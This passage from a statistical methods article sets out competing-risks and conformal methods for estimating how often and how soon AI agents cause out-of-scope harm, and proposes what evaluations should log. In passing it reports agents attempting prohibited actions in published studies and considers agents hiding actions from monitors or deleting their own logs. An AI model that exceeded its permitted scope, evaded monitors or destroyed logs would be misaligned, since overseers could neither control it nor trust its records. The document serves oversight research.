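Halving the harm hazard raises the budget fivefold. Frequent safe stops can remove the limit, but the agent leaves more than half of its tasks undone. In practice, a good agent would mostly stop on tasks it can't finish, so stopping would prevent fewer completions than the table shows.

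Constant hazards are a strong assumption, and Zhao recounts a dispute about them in research on agents' success at tasks of different lengths. Toby Ord first found that a constant hazard of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data well. Later analyses fitted curves in which the hazard can rise or fall, and for leading models it fell as tasks got longer. Zhao objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 2% at every step and the other half 20%. The hazard on each task stays constant, but the pooled hazard falls from 11% at step 1 to 4.5% at step 10 because most episodes on the hard tasks have ended by then.

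When hazards vary from one attempt to the next, Bouke goes back to the full sum and takes the largest K that keeps it within the tolerance. That budget is valid only for the conditions under which the evaluator measured the hazards.

### What the agent tries and what the environment allows

Bouke splits the hazard of an out-of-scope effect, e, into two factors, e = a × b. Here a is the probability that a given attempt is out of scope, and b, the *boundary yield*, is the probability that the environment allows such an attempt. If 40 of 1,000 attempts are out of scope and the permission system blocks 30 of them, then a is 4%, b is 25% and e is 1%.

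Halving either factor halves e, but different people control them. The developer largely controls training and instructions, which mostly affect a and the safe-stop hazard. Whoever runs the environment controls permissions, isolation and credential handling, which mostly affect b.

The split also matters when an agent moves to a new environment. An agent with a = 4% and b = 25% has the same 1% harm hazard as one with a = 1% and b = 100%. In an environment that blocks nothing, the first agent's hazard rises to 4% and the second's stays at 1%. With a completion hazard of 9%, harm would eventually end 31% of the first agent's episodes and 10% of the second's.

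That calculation assumes that a stays the same after the move, but Bouke warns against treating a as a fixed trait of the agent. What an agent tries depends on the tools it finds and on what has already been blocked, and its chance of success depends on what it tries.

Few published figures separate attempts from effects. Yu, Carroll and Bentley, whose study Bouke cites, found that with one model, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In another evaluation, 23 of 25 runs contained an attempt but only 3 had an effect. The second agent looks much safer if only effects are counted, although it made attempts at least as often. These are rates per run, so they don't give the hazard at each attempt.

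A simpler design fixes b in advance. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying and colleagues kept the tools for crossing the limits working throughout, so b equals 1. When they restored the original statement of the limits, the rate of out-of-scope effects fell from 62% to 0%, so Bouke can assign the whole change to a.

A monitor is part of the model only if it can end an episode, in which case it adds to d. If it only observes, an agent that hides its actions changes the log but not the hazards, so the estimates of a and e are both too low.

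The formulas describe one agent. If N agents run independently and each has an incidence of harm F, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ. For ten agents with an incidence of 2% each, that is 18%. Agents that share a model, a task or an environment are unlikely to be independent, and then the chance for the same ten agents can be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

### The Aalen–Johansen estimator on 100 episodes

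The *Aalen–Johansen estimator* estimates the hazards at each step directly from the log, without assuming that they are constant. At each step, it multiplies the estimated share of episodes still running by the share of those at risk that end in harm, then adds up the results.

Suppose an operator runs 100 episodes with a budget of three steps each, and a disk failure destroys the logs of ten of them after step 1.

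| Step | At risk | Harms | Completions | Share running before | Harm added | Share running after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 × 4/100 = 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 70 | 7 | 14 | 0.80 | 0.80 × 7/70 = 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 49 | 7 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.56 × 7/49 = 0.08 | 0.40 |

The estimated incidence by step 3 is 20.0% for harm and 40% for completion. An estimated 40% of episodes reach the budget without harm or completion. In the log itself, 35 episodes reach the budget.

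The raw share of harm is 18 in 100, or 18%, which is too low because it counts the ten lost episodes as harmless. The estimator instead weights each of the 70 episodes still under observation after step 1 by 80/70, so that together they represent all 80 that were still running. The 14 later harms then count as 16, and adding the four at step 1 gives 20 in 100, or 20%.

Treating the completions as censored gives 1 − (0.96 × 0.90 × 0.857), or 25.9%. This is the overestimate described in the previous section, and it is already large after three steps.

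Leaving out the ten lost episodes gives 18 in 90, which is also 20%. The estimates match only because episodes that get past step 1 have the same 20% chance of later harm as all episodes had at the start. For completions, leaving out the lost episodes gives 41% instead of 40%, and with other numbers the error could be much larger.

The estimate depends on why the logs are missing. A disk failure is unrelated to how an episode would have ended, but if an agent deleted its own logs, the lost episodes could be much more dangerous than the 70 that remain. With 100 independent episodes, the estimate also has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a true incidence of 13% or 27% would be compatible with this log. Bouke recommends computing intervals by resampling whole episodes, or whole groups of episodes if they share a task.

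### What published evaluations record

In the audit mentioned earlier, Bouke checked how many of 102 evaluations record enough information for such an estimate. The audit covers evaluations from January 2025 to 26 September 2026 in which an agent acts over several steps and at least one of these is measured: unauthorised action, safe stopping, rule-breaking shortcuts, exhausted budgets or persistence. Bouke searched preprint listings, conference proceedings and the publications of developers and safety institutes, followed citations in both directions, and stopped after two rounds of queries in a row found nothing new. Bouke read 67 evaluations in full, 29 in part or through another source, and 6 only as abstracts.

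One auditor answered the same questions about each evaluation, and a script turned the answers into verdicts on which hazards a reader could estimate.

| What the evaluation does | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Codes an out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
| Codes a safe stop as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Codes both in their own right | 20 |
| Distinguishes blocked attempts from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
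| Releases step-by-step records, at least in part | 26 |
| Merges exhausted budgets with failure | 79 |
| Leaves unclear whether the agent knows its budget | 90 |

No evaluation records everything the full model needs. The closest is a study of reasoning effort that released 840 runs. The study counts attempts in turns and clearly labels exhausted budgets and blocked attempts, but it doesn't label safe stops. Evaluations count attempts in 17 different units, from tool calls to minutes, so hazards from different sources are rarely comparable.

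Some of these counts are imprecise. The 87 combines two outcomes, cheating on a test and having an effect outside the agent's limits, and the first can happen without the second. The 79 includes evaluations whose descriptions omit how they treat exhausted budgets.

To check the coding, a second person answered the questions for 30 of the evaluations without seeing the first set of answers. The two people agreed 90% of the time on whether an evaluation codes an out-of-scope outcome (Cohen's kappa 0.62) and 87% of the time on whether it codes safe stops (kappa 0.73). Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They agreed less often on blocked attempts, exhausted budgets and the release of records (73% to 77%, with kappas between 0.31 and 0.47), and only half the time on the unit of an attempt.

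After tightening the rules, Bouke had 50 evaluations coded again from the originals. The final answers differed from the first auditor's in 108 of 550 decisions. The other 52 were coded only once, so their answers probably contain errors at a similar rate. The main finding is still fairly robust, because if every unclear answer is resolved in the evaluations' favour, the number that code safe stops as a separate outcome rises from 26 to 38, and still none records everything.

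Bouke acknowledges that the questions come from the proposed model and so favour what it requires. The search wasn't exhaustive, so the counts apply only to this collection. Bouke has tried the estimator only on a brief run with a small model, to check that the software works, so there are no published estimates of all four hazards for any real agent.

The proposed remedy is a log with one row per attempt.

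| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Episode, scenario, model and agent, and any group of episodes that share a task |
| Feasibility | Whether the task can be done within the limits, only outside them, or not at all |
| Budget | Attempts allowed, and whether the agent knows the number |
| Attempt | Its number, in a unit fixed in advance |
| Event | Completion, safe stop, blocked attempt, out-of-scope effect, shutdown, continuation or some other ending |
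| Effect | Whether an out-of-scope attempt succeeded |
| Stop attempt | Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the software obeyed |
| Monitor | Absent, watching, or ending the episode at this attempt |
| Aftermath | Any detection, recovery or stop after an out-of-scope effect |
| Final row | Whether the episode ended or ran out of budget |
| Source | Where to find the raw transcript |

Developers who can't release transcripts could publish the counts of each kind of event at each attempt, which are enough to calculate the Aalen–Johansen table above. Feasibility is probably the hardest field to fill in, because someone has to know whether a task has a solution.

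### Making the estimate depend on the task

The Aalen–Johansen estimator gives every task the same estimated chance of each ending. Regression lets the hazards depend on features such as the kind of task or the agent's permissions.

The marshmallow study by Bogdanov and colleagues shows the simplest case, with a single event. Their data has one row for each agent at each step, labelled 1 if the agent took the small reward at that step and 0 if it waited. They fitted a logistic regression to these rows:

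log(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + β · x.

Here α(t) is the baseline for step t, x are the features and β are their effects. Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of taking the reward by 8.65 compared with telling it to act as an adult, so a hazard of 1% would become about 8%. Making the agent question itself before each decision raised the odds by 10%. Letting it see what other agents did made no detectable difference.

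If taking the reward is the only event, the researchers can predict how many agents take it from this hazard alone. If agents could also quit the game, the researchers would need a second hazard for quitting.

Piller, Orsini and colleagues (2025), in *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis*, explain how to extend the method to several endings. The rows stay the same but the label has more values. The 100 episodes above become 219 rows, of which 18 carry the label "harm", 37 "completion" and 164 "continues". A *multinomial logit model* then gives the hazard of ending k as

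h_k(t) = exp(η_k) / (1 + the sum of exp(η_j) over all endings j), where η_k = α_k(t) + β_k · x.

The 1 in the denominator stands for continuing. If the step is the only feature, the fitted hazards equal the observed shares, such as 7/70 for harm at step 2. The cumulative incidence is then the Aalen–Johansen estimate again. With more features, the analyst computes the hazards for a given task and puts them into the same sum.

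A variable can change the hazard of an ending even when its coefficient for that ending is zero. Suppose permission to edit the production database doubles the odds of harm relative to continuing and has a coefficient of zero for completion. At step 2, the permission raises the hazard of harm from 10% to 18.2% and lowers the hazard of completion from 20% to 18.2%, because the probabilities of harm, completion and continuing must add up to one.

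Meir and Gorfine (2023), in *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization*, prefer a form in which each hazard depends only on its own coefficients. An analyst can then fit each ending, such as harm or completion, separately against everything else. In the database example, the hazard of completion would stay at 20%. The separate fits are easier to interpret and compute but somewhat less statistically precise, and they don't guarantee that the hazards add up to less than one.

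Their data resembles an agent log in having several possible endings and a cutoff. Of 25,170 stays in intensive care, 69.0% ended in discharge home, 21.4% in a transfer and 6.1% in death, and observation stopped after 28 days. They also warn against using standard continuous-time software on data recorded in whole steps. In simulations with two competing events, such software gave badly biased baseline hazards even with 50 time points, and agent episodes often have fewer steps than that.

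An operator who cares about only one horizon doesn't need to estimate hazards. *Time-Specific Multinomial Logistic Regression for Competing Risks* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of each ending by a fixed time directly. It weights the cases by one divided by the probability of still being under observation, the same correction that turned 14 harms into 16 above. Its joint model also prevents the chances from adding up to more than 100%, which can happen with a separate logistic regression for each ending.

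Their method also handles a problem that will be common when estimating the risk of harm. If none of the logged episodes with a certain feature ended in harm, ordinary regression pushes that feature's coefficient towards minus infinity and predicts zero risk. But twenty harmless episodes with a new tool, for example, are weak evidence that the tool is safe. Zhou and colleagues add a penalty, the *Firth correction*, which keeps the estimate finite and substantially reduced the bias in their simulations.

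According to Piller and colleagues, any classifier that outputs probabilities for several classes, such as a random forest or boosted trees, can learn from the same rows in place of logistic regression. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) also describes a version with Bayesian trees, which find interactions between features without the user having to specify them. All the rows from one episode have to go into either the training set or the test set, because splitting them between the two would make the test too easy.

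Other features, such as the number of blocked attempts so far, can change during an episode. They may be very useful for predicting the next step, but a prediction made before the episode starts can't use them because their values aren't known yet.

### Checking the predicted probabilities

A flexible model can rank tasks well by risk and still give the wrong probabilities. A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match the observed shares. This is different from the calibration of a conformal bound. Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026) show in *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* that the usual checks of a model's calibration fail when there are several endings.

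One common check, D-calibration, takes the predicted incidence at the time each event happened. If the event is certain to happen eventually, a correct model's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But for the agent with hazards of 0.01 and 0.09, the true incidence of harm never exceeds 0.10, so a correct model's values all lie between 0 and 0.10 and the check rejects it. Another check compares the predictions with a Kaplan–Meier curve, which is too high when there are competing events.

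Alberge and colleagues propose two replacements. One is a version of D-calibration that divides the predicted incidence at the time of the event by its final value, so that the result again runs from 0 to 1. About half of all harms should then come before the predicted incidence reaches half of its final level. This version needs predictions that extend until almost every case has ended, which a short budget may not allow. The theory also assumes continuous time. A tenth of the example agent's harms come at step 1 and share one value, so the values can be only roughly evenly spread.

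The other measure averages the model's predictions over all cases and compares the average with the Aalen–Johansen estimate for each ending at each time. For the 100 episodes above, a model's average predicted risk of harm by step 3 should be close to 20%. This measure is easier to apply to agents because it doesn't need a long horizon. However, a model that predicts 20% for every task passes, so the measure can't show whether the predicted risk is right for any one task.

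They tested six methods on medical and simulated data. On records of breast cancer patients, with 10,000 training cases, the neural networks DeepHit and SurvTRACE had average errors of 0.18 and 0.24 on the second measure, while the other four methods had errors of 0.01 or less. With 100,000 training cases, SurvTRACE's errors on the revised D-calibration fell by more than two thirds, but DeepHit's hardly changed. In that larger experiment, every method except DeepHit did worst on the rarest cause of death. This is a concern for agent logs, where harm is usually the rarest ending.

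The benchmark by Sierra and colleagues is more reassuring. Six methods had broadly similar calibration across five medical datasets, though the neural networks were somewhat worse and DeepHit's calibration worsened at later times. The results may differ because Sierra and colleagues tuned each flexible method, while Alberge and colleagues used the default settings. But Sierra and colleagues also found that models with similar overall scores could assign quite different risks to the same patient.

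Alberge and colleagues suggest two corrections. The simpler one subtracts the average error from every prediction. If a model predicts an average risk of 26% and the Aalen–Johansen estimate is 20%, every task's predicted risk drops by six points. The ranking of the tasks stays the same, but a task with a predicted risk of 3% would fall to −3%. This correction can also make the predicted timing worse. On the breast cancer data, random survival forests passed the revised D-calibration test in 80% of runs before the correction and in none afterwards, although they then always passed the test on averages. The other correction, *temperature scaling*, makes all the predictions at a given time more or less extreme by a common factor. It keeps them between 0 and 1 and seemed to work better on large datasets.

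Both repairs are only as accurate as the Aalen–Johansen estimate they use as a target. If harm ends 1% of episodes, a sample of 1,000 episodes contains about ten that end in harm, and the standard error is about a third of the estimate.

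## Lower bounds on the time of one kind of harm

Ten harms in a log are too few to show whether a model's predicted risks are accurate for each task. Conformal methods don't require accurate risks, because they use held-out episodes to correct the model's bounds. Published conformal methods for event times handle a single event and treat anything else that stops observation as censoring. That doesn't suit an agent that completes most of its tasks, but the methods need only a small change because the operator knows how many steps each episode had available.

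### Bounds when only one event can happen

Assume for now that an episode can end only in harm, at step T, or when its budget C runs out. The split conformal algorithm needs T for every calibration episode, but T is not observed if the budget runs out first. The easiest way around this is to calibrate on the observed time, min(T, C). The observed time is never larger than T, so a valid lower bound on it is also a valid lower bound on T.

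Such a bound can be far too cautious. If an operator tosses a coin to give each episode either 10 or 100 steps, half of the observed times are 10 or less. At α = 0.1, a single bound for all tasks can't exceed step 10, even if the agent never does any harm. Candès and colleagues also proved that if a method is valid for every distribution in which T and C are independent given the features, its bound must also be valid for min(T, C). To get a less cautious bound, an analyst has to know or estimate how the censoring times are generated.

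Their own method uses that knowledge to discard cases with short censoring times. The analyst picks a cutoff, say 100 steps, and drops every episode with a smaller budget, whether or not it ended in harm. In the episodes that remain, min(T, 100) is always known, and the analyst calibrates a lower bound on it.

Dropping episodes can change the mix of tasks. Suppose 80 of 100 repairs had a budget of 100 steps, but only 20 of 100 database jobs did. Repairs make up four fifths of the remaining sample instead of half. Each remaining repair gets a censoring weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each remaining database job a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so that each kind again counts as 100 episodes. The conformal threshold becomes a weighted quantile of the scores. The coverage guarantee is exact if the weights are exact. When the weights are estimated, coverage is approximately right if either they or the model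 of harm times is accurate, a property called *double robustness*.

A single cutoff works badly when step budgets differ a lot between tasks. If repairs get 200 steps and database jobs get 20, any cutoff above 20 removes all the database jobs, and a cutoff of 20 limits the bound for repairs to 20. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2023) lets the cutoff vary with the task. The method starts from candidate bounds q_a(x) that rise with a level a. For example, q_0.05(x) can be the model's estimate of the step by which 5% of episodes on task x have ended in harm.

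An episode can be used to check a candidate only if its budget reaches the bound for its own task, C ≥ q_a(X). The log then shows whether harm came before the bound. The weighted share of these episodes in which it did estimates the *miscoverage*, the probability that harm comes before the bound. The analyst raises a until the estimate exceeds α and keeps the last level at which it did not.

In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, with 2,000 cases and a target of 90%, this procedure came very close to the target. The bound on min(T, C) was too cautious, the fixed cutoff was somewhat less cautious, and a standard Cox regression without conformal calibration fell short of 90%. Very large weights can still make the estimate unstable, so they also tested a version that caps the candidates where long censoring times become rare. With 1,000 calibration cases, the cap keeps the weights below about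 7.

Both cutoff methods need the censoring time of every case, including cases in which the event came first. A clinical study with a fixed closing date can provide these times, and so can an agent's log if it records each episode's budget.

### Budgets set by the experimenter

Researchers who run a language model themselves can go further and choose the censoring times. Davidov and colleagues do this in their study of repeated sampling, where T is the number of responses until the first unsafe one. Because they draw each prompt's budget from a distribution of their own choosing, they know the weights exactly. Their estimate of the miscoverage at level a, from n calibration prompts, is

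α̂(a) = (1/n) × Σ w_a(Xᵢ) × I{Tᵢ < q_a(Xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ}, with w_a(x) = 1/P(q_a(x) ≤ C | X = x).

The indicator I{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A prompt adds its weight to the sum if its budget reached the candidate bound and an unsafe response came before that bound. The chosen bound L is the highest candidate for which this estimate, and the estimate for every lower candidate, is at most α, as in the method of Gui and colleagues.

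The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data,

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n),

where γ is the largest possible weight. It holds for any language model and however poor the predictions are, but the margin under the square root can be large. With 1,000 calibration cases, no weight above 1 and δ = 0.05, it is 14 percentage points, so a nominal 90% bound is only sure to hold 76% of the time.

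Large weights widen the margin, so Davidov and colleagues plan the budgets to keep the weights small. A prompt gets either enough responses to check its candidate bound or none, because a budget that stops short of the bound is wasted. Prompts are selected at random, and those with higher bounds, which need more responses to check, are less likely to be selected.

The same plan would work for agents. For example, there might be a budget of 6,000 steps for 100 tasks with a candidate bound of 25 steps and 100 with a candidate bound of 100. The rule runs each task with probability proportional to one over the square root of its bound, which gives 80% for the first group and 40% for the second. The weights are 1.25 and 2.5. If every run reaches its bound, the expected number of steps is 100 × 0.8 × 25 + 100 × 0.4 × 100 = 6,000. Episodes that finish early would leave some of the budget unused.

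Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences cut in half. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, completed each first half, and an automatic classifier labelled a completion unsafe if its toxicity score exceeded 0.5. They used half of the prompts for training, with 500 responses per prompt, and a fifth for calibration. The experiment used about 30 million responses in total.

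The target was 90% coverage, with average calibration budgets from 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt. Across five runs, coverage with the planned budgets was close to 90% at every budget size and varied little. The model's uncalibrated bounds were too cautious. A simpler design, which drew budgets at random regardless of the prompt, gave invalid and unstable bounds when the average budget was small.

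The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, a maximum weight of 2 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.4 points, so the theorem guarantees 85.6%. Capping the weights at 2 also caps the bounds at twice the average budget. With an average budget of 10 responses per prompt, no bound could exceed 20, however safe the prompt.

Nothing competes with the unsafe response in this experiment. The researchers can always ask for another response, whereas an agent may finish its task.

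### Why a completion time cannot replace the budget

One could put completions into the same formula by letting C be the step at which the agent finishes. *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* (Holmes and Marandon, 2024) does the same in medicine, listing death from another disease as a reason for censoring, along with dropout and the end of the study.

The formula then requires a number that isn't in the log. When an agent wipes the table at step 12, nobody knows at which step it would have finished the task. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes with a budget of 100 steps each, and the candidate bound is 30. By step 30, 30 episodes have ended in harm, 900 have finished and 70 are still running, so the harm came too early in 3% of episodes.

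If completion counts as censoring, the 900 finished episodes drop out because their C is below 30. The estimated miscoverage then depends on how the analyst fills in C for the harmed episodes. Setting it to their budget of 100 gives 30/100, or 30%, and dropping them because they have no completion time gives 0/70, or zero, neither of which is close to 3%.

A complete record of both times wouldn't help, because completion times may depend on T. Even if they didn't, the formula would target the hypothetical risk rather than the cumulative incidence.

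### A bound that counts completed episodes as harm-free

The budget has none of these problems. The repair below is derived from the method of Davidov and colleagues and has not been published.

Let T_k be the cause-specific harm time for harm of kind k, with T_k = ∞ if the episode ends in any other way. Let K be the budget. The operator draws K before the episode starts, by a rule that may depend on the task's features but on nothing else that bears on the outcome. For a candidate bound q(x), the estimated miscoverage is

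α̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(Xᵢ) × I{q(Xᵢ) > T_k,ᵢ and q(Xᵢ) ≤ Kᵢ}, with w(x) = 1/P(q(x) ≤ K | X = x).

Only the meaning of the two times has changed. In the next table, the operator tosses a coin to give each episode a budget of 20 or 40 steps and wants to check a bound of 30 steps. Half of all budgets reach the bound, so the weight is 2.

| Budget | What happens | Harm before step 30? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
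| 40 | The agent wipes the table at step 12 | Yes | 2 |
| 40 | The agent completes the task at step 9 | No | 0 |
| 40 | A monitor shuts the agent down at step 15 | No | 0 |
| 40 | The agent wipes the table at step 35 | No | 0 |
| 20 | The agent wipes the table at step 12 | Yes, but left out | 0 |
| 20 | The budget runs out | Unknown, so left out | 0 |

The completed episode counts as harm-free and stays in the total n. Its budget is still 40, although the agent used only nine steps. The wiped table in the fifth row is clearly visible in the log but contributes nothing, because the double weight in the first row already accounts for such cases.

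To see that the estimate is right on average, take all tasks with the same features x. Since K and T_k are independent among them, the expected contribution of an episode is

w(x) × P(q(x) ≤ K | X = x) × P(T_k < q(x) | X = x) = P(T_k < q(x) | X = x).

The weight cancels the first probability and leaves the true miscoverage. Davidov and colleagues use this argument for a single event, and it does not require T to be finite. The rest of their proof needs a similar check.

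| What the published proof uses | With competing endings |
|---|---|
| A budget that reaches the bound reveals whether the event came first | Still true: any other ending before the bound settles the answer as "no" |
| C and T are independent given X | K and T_k are, if the operator fixes K in advance and the agent doesn't react to it |
| T enters only through the yes-or-no question T < q(X) | T_k = ∞ simply answers "no" |
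| No weight exceeds γ | Requires every candidate bound to have a real chance of falling within the budget |
| The candidate bounds change continuously with the level a | Fails for bounds in whole steps, but a finite list of candidates works too |

One line of the printed proof omits a square root. The theorem still holds with the square root restored, because the stated margin is large enough to cover the difference.

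A finite list of candidates also allows a shorter proof with a smaller margin. Arrange the candidates so that each bound is at least as high as the one before on every task, and let q* be the first whose true miscoverage exceeds α + ε. The procedure can only go wrong by more than ε if it accepts q* or something higher, and for that the estimate for q* has to be at most α. Then an average of n independent numbers between 0 and γ has come out more than ε below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, limits the probability of this to exp(−2nε²/γ²). Setting that equal to δ gives

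ε = γ × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 episodes, weights of 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 points instead of 14. This version requires the operator to draw the budgets separately for each episode. The short proof doesn't cover the planned design of Davidov and colleagues, because each weight in that design depends on all the calibration prompts.

If all episodes have the same budget, the operator doesn't need weights. The operator can assign K to every episode without this kind of harm, assign the step of the harm to every harmed episode, and run ordinary split conformal prediction on these values, which equal min(T_k, K). Average coverage is then at least 1 − α, with no margin. Assigning a completed episode its completion step instead of K would repeat the earlier mistake of treating a quick success as an early harm.

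No candidate may exceed the largest budget, because beyond it P(q(x) ≤ K | X = x) is zero and the weight is infinite. The lower bound is therefore finite, even if the agent has completed ten thousand episodes without harm. An infinite bound, which would mean that the harm never happens, requires evidence about what happens after the last observed step, or the knowledge that every episode ends by then.

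*Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* (Qin, Piao and colleagues, 2024) shows that intervals can cover too few of the true times when a method predicts beyond the range of its data. In a simulation where censoring hid half of the event times, 90% intervals based on a Cox model covered only 72% of the true times. Coverage was 90% when the method instead predicted the smaller of the event time and the largest event time in the data.

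The independence condition holds only if the agent takes the same steps up to the cutoff whatever its budget. Hiding the budget from the agent ensures this, but the bound then applies only to later use in which the agent also doesn't know its budget. The log should also record the original budget, because an episode that an engineer cuts short keeps its original K.

Because shutdowns count as harm-free, the bound describes the agent with its monitor in place.

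### When harm is rare

A lower bound on the time of one kind of harm can pass every check and still give no warning of any harm. Suppose the agent wipes a table in 40 of 1,000 calibration episodes, each time before a common budget of 100 steps runs out. With α = 0.05, an operator accepts harm before the bound in up to 50 of 1,000 episodes. A bound of 100 steps for every task therefore passes, even though it is too late in all 40 episodes in which the agent wiped the table.

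| | Episodes | Harm before step 100 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| Episodes with a wiped table | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Asking for more confidence barely changes this. If the operator wants to be 95% sure that true coverage is at least 95%, then under the binomial distribution, at most 38 harms in 1,000 can be early. The common bound then drops to the step of the 39th harm, and 38 of the 40 harms still come before it.

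A better model doesn't necessarily help either, because the procedure selects the highest bounds that pass. Suppose 900 of the tasks are repairs, with 10 harms, and 100 are database jobs, with 30. A perfect model at the 5% level would set the bound for a database job at the step where about 5 of the 100 jobs have caused harm. It would give the repairs the full 100 steps, since their risk never reaches 5%. About 15 harms in 1,000 would then come too early. The 5% level leaves room for 35 more, so the calibration raises the bound for database jobs until it reaches 100 as well.

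The operator can prevent this by limiting the level a in advance. Davidov and colleagues limit it to reduce sampling, and suggest that 20% is reasonable for a target of 90%. The limit restricts how high the bounds can go but doesn't affect their validity. In the example, a limit of 20% would let about 20 of the 30 harmed database jobs go wrong before their bound. With a limit of 5%, calibration can lower the bounds but can't raise them above the model's own 5% level.

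Calibrating separately on database jobs gives a guarantee for those jobs. With 100 of them and α = 0.05, the conformal threshold is the time of the fifth-earliest harm. If the first five harms came at steps 8, 11, 15, 19 and 22, the bound for all database jobs would be 22. That is much more useful than a bound of 100, but most harms to databases still come after step 22 and count as "covered". The bound can prevent harm only if the operator takes over when a job reaches it.

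An operator who wants the bound to come before nearly every harm needs high coverage among harmed episodes, P(T_k ≥ L(X) | T_k ≤ K). The miscoverage rate over all episodes equals the rate among harmed episodes multiplied by the share of episodes that are harmed. If 4% of episodes are harmed, allowing 5% of harms to occur before the bound means allowing such misses in only 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2% of all episodes.

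Calibrating only on the 40 harmed episodes would achieve this, if future harmed episodes resemble them. If the features don't help predict when harm occurs, the bound would be the step of the second-earliest harm. If that is step 3, a person has to take over at step 3 in every episode that lasts that long, including nearly all of the 960 in which nothing would have gone wrong. A model that predicts *when* a harmful episode goes wrong could give later bounds on some tasks.

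Coverage over all episodes is enough for an operator who wants to know how often harm will occur before a planned handover, but not for one who wants to know whether a person would be there in time when harm does occur.

Davidov and colleagues also warn against picking out the prompts with especially high bounds and assuming that 90% coverage holds among them. For agents, this means the overall guarantee doesn't justify removing supervision from only the tasks with the highest bounds. Those tasks would need their own calibration sample, selected in the same way.

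### Several kinds of harm

An operator worried about both wiped tables and leaked passwords can calibrate one bound on the time of whichever harm comes first. T_k then becomes the step at which either harm ends the episode, and the rest of the formula stays the same. Alternatively, the operator can calibrate a separate bound for each harm and divide the tolerated error rate α between them. If wiped tables come before their bound in at most a share α₁ of episodes, and leaked passwords before theirs in at most α₂, then either harm comes before the earlier of the two bounds in at most α₁ + α₂. Holmes and Marandon similarly split α equally between two sources of error in their own method.

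Splitting the tolerance equally between kinds of harm can leave much of it unused. Suppose that at every step an agent has a 0.4% chance of wiping a database table, a 0.1% chance of leaking a password and a 9.5% chance of completing the task. The operator tolerates harm in 4% of episodes.

| Division of the 4% | Bound for wiped tables | Bound for leaked passwords | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|
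| One bound on any harm | – | – | 16 |
| 2% and 2% | 7 | The budget | 7 |
| 3.2% and 0.8% | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5% and 3.5% | 2 | The budget | 2 |

Passwords leak in fewer than 2% of episodes, so if the tolerance is split equally between the two harms, the half assigned to leaked passwords goes unused. Before step 7, only 2.3% of episodes have ended in any harm. Splitting the tolerance in proportion to the two hazards recovers the full bound of 16, but the operator must estimate those hazards on the training data. Choosing the split after seeing the calibration results would invalidate the guarantee.

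Small shares also require more data. An ordinary conformal bound needs at least 124 calibration episodes at α = 0.008, compared with 24 at α = 0.04.

The single bound is therefore the better choice if all harms matter equally, but separate bounds make sense if some harms matter more than others. The last row of the table limits wiped tables to 0.5% and allows up to 3.5% for leaked test passwords. This puts the bound for wiped tables at step 2, so a person would have to watch almost from the start. An operator might still accept that for tasks that touch a production database, or might remove the permission to delete tables instead.

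Calculating each bound at the full α and then reading them together is a mistake, because with five kinds of harm and α = 0.05, at least one bound could fail in as many as 25% of episodes.

### Lost logs

Things other than budgets can also cut off a record. If a disk fails at step 14, the log doesn't show what happened afterward, and if an episode ended before the failure, nobody knows when its log would have been lost. Statisticians call this *general right censoring*. Qin and colleagues point out that the fixed and adaptive cutoffs don't work in this case, because an analyst can't select the cases with C ≥ 100 when C is missing for every case in which the event came first.

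For one kind of harm, the earlier example of 100 episodes suggests a solution. There, each harm after the loss of ten logs counted for 80/70 of an episode. More generally, let G(t | x) be the probability that a log survives through step t on a task with features x. With a common budget, the estimated miscoverage of a bound q(x) is

α̂ = (1/n) × (the sum of 1/G(T_k,ᵢ | Xᵢ) over all recorded harms with T_k,ᵢ < q(Xᵢ)).

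This is also a derivation. Completed episodes and episodes with lost logs add nothing to the sum but still count in n. In the example, the estimate matches the Aalen–Johansen estimate. It needs the same assumption that losses are unrelated to what the agent would do next, here among tasks with the same features. Software for single events often weights each case by the chance of observing its event time, which makes no sense for a completed episode because its event time is infinite, while its record is settled at the step of completion.

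Published methods for general right censoring differ mainly in how they replace the missing information. Mao (2026) explains in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* that Sesia and Svetnik fill in the censoring times that earlier events have hidden and then apply the cutoff methods. For an agent, the analyst would have to fill in a loss time after each completion as well as after each harm.

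*Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (2025), by the same two authors, puts upper and lower limits on each person's chance of surviving past a given time. The basic version relies on an accurate model of censoring. A second version widens the limits where necessary to include the survival model's prediction, and its limits are approximately right if either the censoring model or the survival model is accurate.

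Farina and colleagues (2026) use weights but also use information from the lost cases. According to Mao, they add a prediction of whether the bound will hold, based on the features and on how long the case went without an event. If a log breaks off after 60 of 100 steps without harm, those 60 steps still inform the prediction. For agents, the prediction also has to allow for the chance that the agent would have completed the task in the last 40 steps. A model would overstate the remaining risk if it treated the agent as working until it either caused harm or ran out of budget.

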